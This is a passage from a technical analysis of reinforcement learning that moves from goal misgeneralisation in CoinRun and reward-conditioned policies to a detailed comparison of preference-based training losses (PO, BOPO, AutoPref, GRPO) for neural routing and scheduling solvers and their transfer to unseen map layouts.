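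Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a policy keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, since a capable policy can do more damage than an incompetent one. It differs from a reward shift because the levels changed between training and test, but the reward for the coin was 10 in both.

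The training data were equally consistent with both goals. A second reward that paid 10 for reaching the end of the level and ignored the coin would have given every training episode the same score, because the coin was always at the end. PPO computes its updates from the episodes' states, actions and rewards, so with the same starting network and random seed it would have produced the same policy under either reward. Preference comparisons between training episodes would not have helped, because every episode that reached the coin also reached the end.

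The goal the policy learns then depends on what the network and training method learn most easily. Running right is probably simpler to learn than recognising a coin and finding a way to it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that policies will also tend to learn a substitute goal that brings reward more often than the real one.

Their other experiments varied the substitute goal:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, policies went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a small region around the corner was not enough to prevent this, and policies relied on location until the region was quite large.
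- Policies trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour had mattered more than shape.
- In a game where keys open chests and only chests pay, policies trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to collect keys. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

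The value function in CoinRun had learned yet another goal. It gave its highest values to screens where the player was touching the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. A policy that followed the value function would have stopped at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the player reached it, the player kept moving right and passed through.

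One way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill is to compare two explanations of a player's path: that the player is heading for some goal, or that it is following a fixed rule from observations to actions. In a test on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, one player went to the old location of a goal that had been moved, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that this player was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a player that wandered at random until it came upon a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the method cannot yet settle the question for a game such as CoinRun.

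Training on more varied levels greatly reduced the failure, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of them, and higher percentages reduced it further. In those levels a policy that runs past the coin misses the reward, so pursuing the two goals no longer leads to the same updates. In routing, the choice of training maps has a similar effect.

### Making the reward an input

Training on more varied levels helps when the goal is fixed but the training data leave it ambiguous. If the goal itself changes, the policy needs an input that describes the new reward. The simplest such policy takes a goal as input, as in the grid example when the input names the rewarded corner. Three other methods accept a wider range of rewards.

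Successor features apply when the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top w$. The vector $\phi$ records what happens at a step and $w$ is how much each feature pays. For a policy $\pi$, the successor features are the expected discounted totals of those features from a given state and action onwards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\, a_0=a\Big].$$

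Because the reward is linear in the features, so is the expected return:

$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

A program that has stored $\psi^\pi$ can therefore find the value of the policy under any new weights with one multiplication.

On the grid, let the features record entering A and entering B. For the policy that goes to A, the successor features at the start are $(0.9, 0)$ for going up and $(0.73, 0)$ for going right, because going right first makes the route four moves long. If the reward is now 1 for entering B and 0 for entering A, the weights are $(0, 1)$ and both actions have a value of 0. These values are correct for a policy that always ends at A, but they don't show how to reach B. The usual solution is to store several policies and choose the action with the highest value under any of them. With a second policy that goes to B, the values are 0.73 for going up and 0.9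 for going right, so the program goes right. It still could not respond to a reward for entering the top-right corner, because no feature records that.

Forward-backward representations remove the need to choose features by hand. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, describe the method, which starts from the successor measure $\mathcal{M}^\pi(s,a,s',a')$. This is the expected discounted number of times that a policy will take action $a'$ in state $s'$ after starting with $s$ and $a$. Multiplying each of these numbers by the reward of the pair and adding up gives the expected return, for any reward:

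$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} \mathcal{M}^\pi(s,a,s',a')\, r(s',a').$$

The full table is far too large to store, so two networks approximate it. The forward network $F$ describes where the policy goes from $(s,a)$, and the backward network $B$ describes $(s',a')$ as a destination. Let $\rho(s',a')$ be the share of the recorded data that consists of that pair. The approximation is

$$\mathcal{M}^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),$$

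where $z$ is a vector, often of a few hundred numbers, that tells the policy which task to perform. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big].$$

Training uses recorded behaviour without any rewards. Given a reward function afterwards, the program multiplies the backward vector of each recorded state-action pair by that pair's reward, averages the results, and passes the average to the policy as $z$. The policy then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. In principle, this gives the optimal policy for any reward with no further training.

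In practice, the quality of the answer depends on the two networks and the recordings. Yang and colleagues point out that training usually draws $z$ at random from a standard distribution, so a particular task may need a vector unlike those the networks were trained on. They infer $z$ from preference comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Because this alone can work poorly, they also fine-tune both networks on the comparisons, which removes part of the appeal of a method that needs no retraining.

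*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, March 2026) introduces a way to train one policy on many versions of a reward. Robot rewards are often weighted sums of components such as progress and energy use. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, w)$ receives the weights $w$ as an input along with the state. It collects all its experience under one standard set of weights, but the program stores the reward components separately. When training on a stored step, the program can therefore draw new weights and recompute the reward. Suppose a step scored 3 for progress and −1 for energy. With both weights at 1, the reward is 2. With weights of 0.25 and 4, it is $0.75 - 4 = -3.25$, so the same movement is now penalized.

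In the experiments, half of each training batch used the standard weights and half used alternatives. One version multiplied each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4, and another used the rewards of different tasks for the same robot. Across 23 simulated control tasks, the random scaling improved performance even under the standard reward. Leaving the weights out of the policy's input lowered performance by up to 40%, so the benefit did not come just from seeing varied rewards.

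The tests more relevant to reward shift changed the network's input after training but kept the network itself fixed. A simulated cheetah changed its running speed, a one-legged hopper changed its standing height, and a humanoid changed the force of its movements. They performed comparably to a policy that had collected experience under all the rewards, while an ordinary policy could not adjust.

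Switching to a different task was harder. Nauman and colleagues trained policies on each of eight humanoid tasks and moved them to the other seven. For the best pairs of tasks, the policy reached up to 40% of optimal performance before any further training and up to 90% after 250,000 more steps under the new reward.

Even these results show only limited adaptation, because the policy had already trained on the alternative rewards. It had never collected experience under them, but it had learned from them using stored steps. Behaviour that the standard reward seldom produces is also hard to learn this way. For example, a policy that always runs leaves few recordings of standing still to learn from. Nauman and colleagues add that there is not yet a principled way to tell which rewards will help each other and which will interfere.

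### "Different reward functions" in routing

POMO, which Pan and colleagues used for their test on unseen layouts, has none of these inputs. The reward in that test is still route length, although their phrase "different reward functions in new distributions" literally describes a reward shift.

The layout of the cities does change, and so does the typical solution length. The average reference solution for grid maps is about twice as long as that for clustered maps, both in the TSP (7.79 against 3.66) and in the CVRP (15.59 against 7.79). The solver never receives these lengths, so a difference in their scale cannot affect its choices in a zero-shot test.

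The scale of the advantage could matter if training continued on the new maps or covered several layouts from the start. A tour 1% longer than average has an advantage of about −0.04 on a clustered map and −0.08 on a grid map, so REINFORCE would weight the second twice as heavily. A preference comparison does not depend on this difference. That would be a sensible reason to use preferences when training on mixed layouts, but here both versions of the solver learned from uniform maps only.

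On another reading, the reward $r(x,\tau)$ is a separate function of the tour for each map $x$. Moving one city changes the tour lengths, so every map has its own reward function. The phrase is then true, but it applies equally to two uniform maps and adds nothing to the statement that the solver does badly on unfamiliar layouts.

The coin experiment suggests that a solver may learn habits that give short tours on uniform maps but not on others, as if it were pursuing a substitute goal. POMO's sweep around the map may be one such habit. But the analogy with CoinRun is loose, since POMO's tours on clustered maps with 100 cities are only a few per cent too long, which looks more like reduced skill than a different aim. There is also no obvious reason why learning from preferences would prevent such habits. Pan and colleagues derive their preferences from the same tour lengths as the reward,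 so when a habit gives the shorter tour on a uniform map, the preference reinforces it, just as the reward does.

The same labels would mislead a solver after a real reward shift. Suppose a delivery van leaves a depot, visits every customer and returns. Tour X is 8.0 long, and its last leg back to the depot is 0.1. Tour Y is 8.2 long, and its last leg is 0.9. Training on length favors X, whether the signal is a number or a comparison. If the dispatcher now wants the last customer served as early as possible, Y is better, because the van reaches that customer after a distance of 7.3 instead of 7.9. A solver trained on comparisons of length has no more information about the new goal than one trained with REINFORCE.

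Pan and colleagues do use a different reward in their scheduling experiments, where the aim is to finish all jobs as early as possible, but they train separate solvers for it. They also suggest preference training for problems in which a good reward is hard to write down but people can compare solutions, such as problems with several competing aims. That could make it easier to teach a solver a new aim, although the solver would still need new comparisons and further training. Their results on unseen layouts can instead show whether comparisons of length teach a solver habits that carry over better to new maps.

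## How preference comparisons replace numerical rewards in training

Researchers call at least three methods "preference learning". Pan and colleagues attribute reduced overfitting to training no longer needing true rewards, but that explanation fits some of these methods better than their own, Preference Optimization (PO).

### Three methods called preference learning

One method starts with people, who compare pairs of solutions, and a program then fits a reward model to their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If $\hat r(\tau)$ is the score of solution $\tau$, the probability that someone prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

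$$p(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat r(\tau_1) - \hat r(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A solution that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. The program adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the model's scores. Nobody has to write down a reward, but the choices may conflict. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three.

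Other methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on labelled pairs. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) describes as training on a fixed dataset of human judgements. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, while keeping the policy close to a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It computes the reward from the log-ratio of the two policies, which *Follow the Winners* (2026) writes as $r = \beta \ln(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

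PO belongs to neither group, because a program computes its labels from a known reward. The program samples several tours for a map, measures them and marks the shorter tour in each pair as preferred. In Pan and colleagues' published code, the loss function takes the list of rewards as its first input. PO therefore needs the true reward just as much as REINFORCE does, and discards only the sizes of the differences. Computing the labels this way takes almost no effort and keeps them consistent with each other, and training always uses fresh tours from the current policy.

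The source of the labels and the form of the loss are separate choices. In *Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine DPO's loss with labels based on tour length. They first train their solver to imitate tours from a conventional solver, then train it on pairs of its own tours, regularly replacing the reference policy with the current one.

### Deriving the PO loss

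PO is meant to solve a problem that arises late in training. As a solver improves, the tours it samples for a map become almost equally long, so their advantages approach zero and REINFORCE's updates shrink. Pan and colleagues argue that this slows learning and leaves the solver stuck with tours it could still improve.

Their derivation starts from a standard objective that also rewards variety:

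$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[r(x,\tau)\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_\tau \pi(\tau \mid x)\log \pi(\tau \mid x).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tours, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. Now define

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,\tau)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_\tau e^{r(x,\tau)/\alpha}.$$

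Substituting this into the objective gives $\alpha \log Z(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. With $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, $\pi^*$ makes a tour of length 7.76 about 7.4 times as likely as one of length 7.86, since $e^{0.10/0.05} = e^2$.

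No program can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible tour, and 100 cities have more than $10^{155}$ of them. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,\tau) = \alpha \log \pi^*(\tau \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every tour of a given map, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model, with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives

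$$p_\theta(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\log \pi_\theta(\tau_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau_2 \mid x)]\big).$$

When $\tau_1$ is the shorter tour in a pair, the loss is $-\log p_\theta(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid x)$. Training therefore resembles classification, with the policy predicting the shorter tour by giving it the higher probability.

Adding up the gradients over all pairs gives an update with the same form as REINFORCE. Each tour's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ has a coefficient, but the coefficient is no longer the advantage. Writing $\ell(\tau)$ for $\alpha \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$, it is, up to a constant factor,

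$$c(\tau) = \sum_{\tau' \text{ longer}} \sigma\big(\ell(\tau') - \ell(\tau)\big) \;-\; \sum_{\tau' \text{ shorter}} \sigma\big(\ell(\tau) - \ell(\tau')\big).$$

Training raises a tour's probability for each longer tour in the sample and lowers it for each shorter one. The size of each change depends on the probabilities the policy currently gives the two tours. Their lengths determine only which tour is preferred.

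The derivation has a gap in how it handles the labels. In the Bradley–Terry model, the better option sometimes loses, and how often it wins shows the size of the difference. If the labels followed the model, a tour would win 50.5% of comparisons when it was shorter by 0.02 and 52.5% when it was shorter by 0.10. Enough such labels would lead the policy to $\pi^*$. PO instead labels the shorter tour the winner every time, so the labels don't show how much shorter it is. The loss then has no finite optimum, because a larger probability ratio always fits the labels better. Pan and colleagues point out that the model can represent a near-certain preference only with an enormous difference in scores. PO's final policy therefore need not be $\pi^*$, although the loss comes from an objective that rewards variety. The evidence that PO explores more comes from experiments, in which the PO solver's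 choices had clearly higher entropy early in training than those of the REINFORCE solver.

### A worked example

Suppose a solver samples three tours of the same map, with lengths 7.76, 7.78 and 7.86. The mean is 7.80, so POMO's advantages are +0.04, +0.02 and −0.06. If the policy gives the three tours equal probabilities, every $\sigma$ in PO's formula is 0.5. The shortest tour wins twice, the middle one wins once and loses once, and the longest loses twice, so PO's coefficients are +1, 0 and −1.

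If all the differences were a hundred times smaller, with lengths of 7.7600, 7.7602 and 7.7610, the advantages would fall to +0.0004, +0.0002 and −0.0006, but PO's coefficients would still be +1, 0 and −1. The coefficients would also stay the same if the program measured the tours in different units, added a constant to every length or used the logarithm of the length, because none of these changes the order.

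The example also shows that PO ignores how much better one tour is than another. The middle tour is nearly as good as the best one, and REINFORCE makes it more likely. PO does not change its probability, and would do the same if the middle tour were 7.85 long.

The coefficients change when the policy favours one of the tours. Suppose it prefers the longest, with $\ell$ equal to 2 for that tour and 0 for the others. The coefficients become +1.38, +0.38 and −1.76, so PO pushes the policy harder away from the longest tour. If the policy instead preferred the shortest tour by the same margin, the two pairs containing that tour would each have a weight of only 0.12.

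How much this matters depends on $\alpha$, which Pan and colleagues set to 0.05 for POMO on the TSP. At that value, $\ell$ differs by 1 between two tours when one is $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely as the other. The weight of a correctly ordered pair then falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Such ratios are possible because a tour's probability is a product of about 100 factors, but when tours have more similar probabilities, each tour's coefficient is close to half its net wins (wins minus losses).

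For POMO on the CVRP, they replaced the sigmoid with an exponential function. The loss for a pair is then $-\alpha[\log \pi_\theta(\tau_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau_2 \mid x)]$, so every comparison has the same weight, and the coefficients in the example are +2, 0 and −2. This version of PO is REINFORCE with each tour's advantage replaced by its rank, measured as wins minus losses.

PO learned faster than REINFORCE in the original experiments. On the TSP with 100 cities, POMO took 400 epochs to reach an average tour length of 7.785 when trained with PO, and about 1,600 epochs when trained with REINFORCE. Its final gap on new uniform maps was 0.07% with PO and 0.15% with REINFORCE.

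Comparisons also make it easy to learn from improved tours. In a final stage of training, Pan and colleagues ran 2-opt, which reverses part of a tour when that shortens it, on each sampled tour. They then trained the policy to prefer the improved tour to the original, which reduced the gap to 0.03%. REINFORCE would need a correction to learn from the improved tours, because its formula assumes that the policy sampled them.

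Xu and colleagues use the same technique for a different reason. They argue that the gradient vanishes when the two tours in a pair are almost equally long. This seems to contradict the case for PO, because neither PO's loss nor DPO's contains the difference in length. A possible explanation is that tours of similar length are often similar in other ways. If two tours start with the same 90 cities, those steps have the same gradients, which cancel when one tour's gradient is subtracted from the other's, even if the loss ignores the sizes of rewards.

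### BOPO and comparisons with the best tour

BOPO, the method of Liao and colleagues, also computes preferences from a known objective, but it uses fewer pairs and its loss includes some information about how much better one solution is than the other. For each map or scheduling problem, it samples many solutions and adds one greedy solution. It then sorts them by quality, keeps some at equal intervals in the ranking, and pairs the best with each of the others it kept. In the 100-city TSP experiments, BOPO kept 16 solutions out of 256, which gives 15 pairs instead of the 120 that 16 solutions could form.

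For a better solution $y_w$ and a worse solution $y_l$, with costs $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{g(y_l)}{g(y_w)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of steps needed to build the solution. The cost ratio makes the update larger when the worse solution is much worse. On the TSP it does very little. In the worked example, the ratio is 1.003 for the pair with the middle tour and 1.013 for the pair with the longest.

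The choice of pairs matters more. When the three tours are equally likely, BOPO's coefficients for them are +1.01, −0.50 and −0.51, before all three are divided by the number of steps and pairs. BOPO therefore makes the middle tour less likely, even though it is better than average. Liao and colleagues justify comparing every solution with the best one by arguing that only the best counts in the end. *SSPO* (2026) criticises such methods for discarding information from the other solutions, and instead gives each sampled solution its own weight, based on the solutions' structural similarity.

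Liao and colleagues tested each component of their method on job-shop scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs on several machines as early as possible. On one benchmark, the full method had an average gap of 13.3%, compared with 14.1% when the same number of pairs came from all possible combinations. In a separate test on the same benchmark, the gap rose from 12.9% to 13.2% without the cost ratio and to 13.6% with DPO's loss. On another benchmark, the choice of loss made almost no difference.

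Another experiment tested whether BOPO's advantage came from its selection of solutions rather than from the comparisons. On the TSP with 50 cities, the gap was 0.042% for ordinary POMO, 0.009% for BOPO, and 0.081% when POMO's usual REINFORCE loss was applied to BOPO's selected tours. This suggests that the pairwise loss was responsible. The test is somewhat unfair to REINFORCE, though, which assumes that the tours are random samples from the policy, whereas BOPO adds a greedy tour and filters the rest.

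### AutoPref and losses found by search

*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats loss design as a search problem. It splits a preference loss into two short programs. One computes the loss for a pair, and the other sets that pair's weight relative to the others. PO gives every pair a weight of 1. BOPO gives a weight of 1 to its selected pairs that include the best solution and 0 to all others.

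A language model proposes programs for the loss and for the weights. AutoPref rejects any program that fails to run, favours the worse solution, or gives noticeably different results when all costs are multiplied by a positive number or increased by a constant. It also rejects weighting programs that treat all pairs almost equally. It then uses each remaining program to train solvers briefly, from both a random and a partly trained starting point, and builds on the most successful programs. The search finds the loss before the weights because searching for both together would take too much compute.

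The result for the TSP brings the differences in length back. For a pair whose lengths differ by $\Delta o$ and whose log-probabilities differ by $\Delta p$, the weight is

$$\omega = \operatorname{clip}\left[\frac{\Delta o}{m_o} \cdot \frac{|\Delta p|}{\sigma_p}\right],$$

where $m_o$ is the median absolute deviation of the sampled lengths, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the log-probabilities, and "clip" keeps the weight between fixed limits. In the worked example, $m_o$ is 0.02, so the first fraction is 1, 4 and 5 for the three pairs. Those values stay the same if all the differences shrink a hundredfold. The weight therefore keeps the relative sizes of the differences within a map and removes only their overall scale.

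Gu and colleagues argue that PO's equal weights let near-ties outweigh more informative comparisons. Their ablation only partly supports this. Adding the new weights to PO's loss shortened the average 100-city tour by 0.0011, while the new loss with equal weights shortened it by 0.0039. Using both shortened it by 0.0067.

They also retrained the earlier methods with the same network and training budget for each problem. The table gives the optimality gaps in percent when the test maps are the same size as the training maps.

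| Problem | POMO with REINFORCE | PO | BOPO | AutoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 50 cities | 0.114 | 0.139 | 0.220 | 0.019 |
| TSP, 100 cities | 0.185 | 0.174 | 1.148 | 0.088 |
| TSP, 1,000 cities | 35.0 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 9.4 |
| CVRP, 50 customers | 0.937 | 1.201 | 1.716 | 0.686 |
| CVRP, 100 customers | 1.121 | 1.449 | 3.183 | 1.022 |
| CVRP, 1,000 customers | 6.62 | 6.97 | 7.16 | 3.41 |

PO beat REINFORCE by a wide margin on the TSP with 1,000 cities, beat it narrowly with 100 cities, and lost in the other four cases. In job-shop scheduling with 15 jobs and 15 machines, PO had a gap of 36.8%, compared with 8.1% for BOPO. Pan and colleagues found the opposite on the CVRP with 100 customers, where PO reduced POMO's gap from 1.76% to 1.37%. They tuned $\alpha$ separately for each combination of problem and network, so different settings may explain the disagreement. At the least, PO's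 advantage over REINFORCE on familiar maps depends on the problem and the set-up.

### Whether PO is more than reward normalisation

A simpler way to stop the advantages from shrinking is to divide them by their standard deviation. Jin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Pointerformer*, do this for the tours of each map:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

In the worked example, the standard deviation is 0.043 and the normalised advantages are +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39. Like PO's coefficients, they stay the same when the differences shrink a hundredfold. (The published definition of $\sigma_r$ lacks a square root. Dividing by the variance instead would make the advantages grow a hundredfold in this example.)

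Pointerformer already normalises its rewards, but when Pan and colleagues trained it with PO, its gap on 100-city maps fell from 0.15% to 0.06%, about as large an improvement as POMO's. This is good evidence that PO does more than make training independent of the reward's scale, which alone should not have helped Pointerformer. However, the evidence comes from one solver, and the missing square root leaves some doubt about how well the original training normalised the rewards.

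The difference is easier to see once REINFORCE is also written in terms of pairs. The advantage of a tour over the mean of $N$ tours is the average of its advantages over each of them, $r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (r_i - r_j)$, so

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_j)\big).$$

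POMO therefore already compares every pair of tours. The methods differ in how much weight they give each pair. The coefficients below are for the worked example with equal probabilities, and only their ratios within a row matter.

| Method | Weight of a pair | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a mean baseline | Difference in length | +0.04, +0.02, −0.06 |
| REINFORCE with normalised rewards | Difference in length, relative to the spread | +0.93, +0.46, −1.39 |
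| PO, exponential | 1 | +2, 0, −2 |
| PO, Bradley–Terry | Higher if the policy favours the longer tour | +1, 0, −1 |
| BOPO | As above, times the length ratio, for pairs with the best tour only | +1.01, −0.50, −0.51 |

PO ranks tours instead of using the differences between their lengths, as normalisation does, so it is less sensitive to a single bad tour. For tours of length 7.76, 7.78, 7.80 and 9.00, the normalised advantages are +0.61, +0.58, +0.54 and −1.73, so REINFORCE gives the three good tours nearly equal weight. If the policy assigns all four tours equal probability, PO's coefficients are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The Bradley–Terry version of PO also gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The exponential version uses ranks alone, so comparing the two shows what the extra weighting adds. Pan and colleagues found that the Bradley–Terry version did better on the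 TSP with 100 cities, while the exponential version was more effective on larger or harder problems.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, shows a similar link between rewards and preferences. It samples several answers to a prompt and normalises their rewards with the same formula that Jin and colleagues use for tours. If there are only two answers and their rewards differ, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the normalised advantages are always +1 and −1. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with groups of two, GRPO's normalised rewards amount to pairwise comparisons. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) notes.

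*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a related result for larger groups when each answer is simply right or wrong. If $m$ of $K$ answers are right and $n$ are wrong, the update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+} - \bar s^{-}\big),$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ and $\bar s^{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. DPO's update is also a weighted sum of differences between preferred and rejected answers, so the two methods differ only in their positive weights. The proof ignores clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update.

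*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this connection to explain a report that GRPO with two answers per prompt matched GRPO with 16. The guide adds that two answers work best when the model is right 30% to 70% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, both answers are wrong 81% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the prompt.

These results apply only partly to routing. When every reward is 0 or 1, two different rewards always differ by 1, so comparing them loses no information. Tour lengths can differ by any amount, so a comparison loses the size of the difference, and with more than two tours, ranks and normalised rewards lead to different updates.

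### Why scale invariance does not imply better transfer

The shrinking advantages may also be less harmful than they seem. Jin et al. and Liao et al. both train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If all advantages shrink a hundredfold, Adam soon restores the steps to about their former size. Adam cannot correct the imbalance within a batch, where maps whose tours vary widely still outweigh the others. Normalisation and PO both reduce this imbalance.

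None of this directly addresses performance on unfamiliar maps. With scale invariance, a solver trained on distances in miles would receive the same updates as one trained on distances in kilometres. But a solver trained with PO, like one trained with the other methods, learns nothing about clusters if all its training maps are uniform. If scale invariance were enough to improve transfer, dividing by the standard deviation should improve it too.

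PO could still improve transfer indirectly. A solver with higher entropy early in training samples a wider range of partial tours, which may prepare it better for unusual situations. A solver that does better on uniform maps may also do somewhat better elsewhere. Pan and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss limits overfitting on small problems because it updates the policy less on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. These effects would depend on the problem, and scale-invariant labels do not guarantee any of them. For example, PO's labels are just as scale-invariant on selective problems, where the solver also chooses which items to include, but *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) found that PO transferred far worse than POMO to larger instances of these problems.

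## Preference-trained solvers on unseen routing and scheduling problems

Pan and colleagues support their claim about overfitting with a single experiment. They trained POMO on uniform maps twice, once with REINFORCE and once with PO, then tested both solvers on five other layouts without further training. They used 10,000 test maps per layout. Judging by the tour lengths, each map probably had about 100 cities or customers. The table gives average optimality gaps in percent, measured against the conventional solvers LKH (for the TSP) and HGS (for the CVRP).

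| Layout | TSP, REINFORCE | TSP, PO | CVRP, REINFORCE | CVRP, PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 2.09 | 1.12 | 2.28 | 1.73 |
| Expansion | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| Explosion | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Grid | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Implosion | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

PO did better in all ten comparisons, and its lead was largest on clustered maps. When Xiao and colleagues trained POMO on clustered maps instead of uniform ones, POMO's gap on clustered maps fell from 1.97% to 0.29%. PO achieved roughly half of that reduction without training on any clustered maps.

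### Better transfer or better optimisation

PO also did better on new uniform maps (0.07% against 0.15% on the TSP, and 1.37% against 1.76% on the CVRP). A solver that has improved everywhere may be better overall but still overfit as much as before.

Let $g(p)$ be a solver's gap on its training distribution and $g(q)$ its gap on another one. The cost of specialisation is the difference $g(q) - g(p)$. Now suppose that a new training method multiplies every gap by the same factor $k$, say one half. The cost of specialisation becomes

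$$k\,g(q) - k\,g(p) = k\,\big(g(q) - g(p)\big),$$

so it halves too, although the method does nothing in particular for unfamiliar maps. A reduction in percentage points therefore can't tell better transfer from better optimisation. The next table gives PO's improvement over REINFORCE both in percentage points and as a share of the REINFORCE gap.

| Layout | TSP, points | TSP, share | CVRP, points | CVRP, share |
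|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (training) | 0.08 | 53% | 0.39 | 22% |
| Clustered | 0.97 | 46% | 0.55 | 24% |
| Expansion | 0.26 | 43% | 0.17 | 13% |
| Explosion | 0.14 | 70% | 0.21 | 22% |
| Grid | 0.12 | 75% | 0.23 | 27% |
| Implosion | 0.10 | 67% | 0.22 | 25% |

Measured in points, PO's gain was larger on every new TSP layout than on uniform maps, which looks like better transfer. But on CVRP, its gain was larger on uniform maps than on four of the five new layouts, which suggests the opposite.

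Most of the contrast disappears when PO's improvement is measured as a share of the REINFORCE solver's gap. On the CVRP, PO removed 22% of the gap on uniform maps and an average of 22% on the new layouts. On the TSP, it removed 53% and 60%. The TSP average is slightly higher on the new layouts because of the explosion, grid and implosion maps, where the REINFORCE solver did about as well as on uniform maps and so showed almost no specialisation for PO to reduce. The shares on these maps are sensitive to tiny differences in tour length. If PO's gap on grid maps had been 0.07% instead of 0.04%, its tours would have been only 0.002 longer, but its share would have fallen from 75% to 56%. On the clustered and expansion layouts, where the REINFORCE solver did do worse than on uniform maps, PO removed a smaller share of the gap than it did on uniform maps.

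On the simplest reading, PO removes about half of POMO's gap on the TSP and about a fifth on the CVRP, regardless of how the cities are distributed. This is useful for clustered maps whatever the cause, but it only weakly supports the claim that PO mitigates overfitting, because a solver that had merely learned its training task better could produce the same results.

A better test would compare two solvers that are equally good on uniform maps. Pan and colleagues had such a pair, since PO reached the same tour length after 400 epochs as REINFORCE did after about 1,600. If that PO solver did better on clustered maps than the REINFORCE solver, it would be because it transfers better. Pan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

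Better optimisation alone may help. In the 2020 experiments by Joshi and colleagues, solvers trained by reinforcement learning kept improving on larger maps as training continued. Preference training can also be faster without producing a much better solver. Xu and colleagues trained one network for 1,000-city maps with DPO and with PPO, starting from the same supervised warm-up. The gap was 4.84% with DPO after 10.2 hours and 4.88% with PPO after 34.5 hours. If POMO behaves similarly, a long enough REINFORCE run would remove part of PO's lead. However, Xu and colleagues trained and tested on maps of the same size, so their result is not direct evidence about transfer.

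### How far the figures can be compared

Comparing the gains on uniform maps with those on new layouts assumes that Pan and colleagues tested the solvers the same way both times. This is plausible for the TSP, because the REINFORCE solver's gaps on grid and implosion maps almost equal its gap on uniform maps, and Askari and colleagues found the same pattern for POMO.

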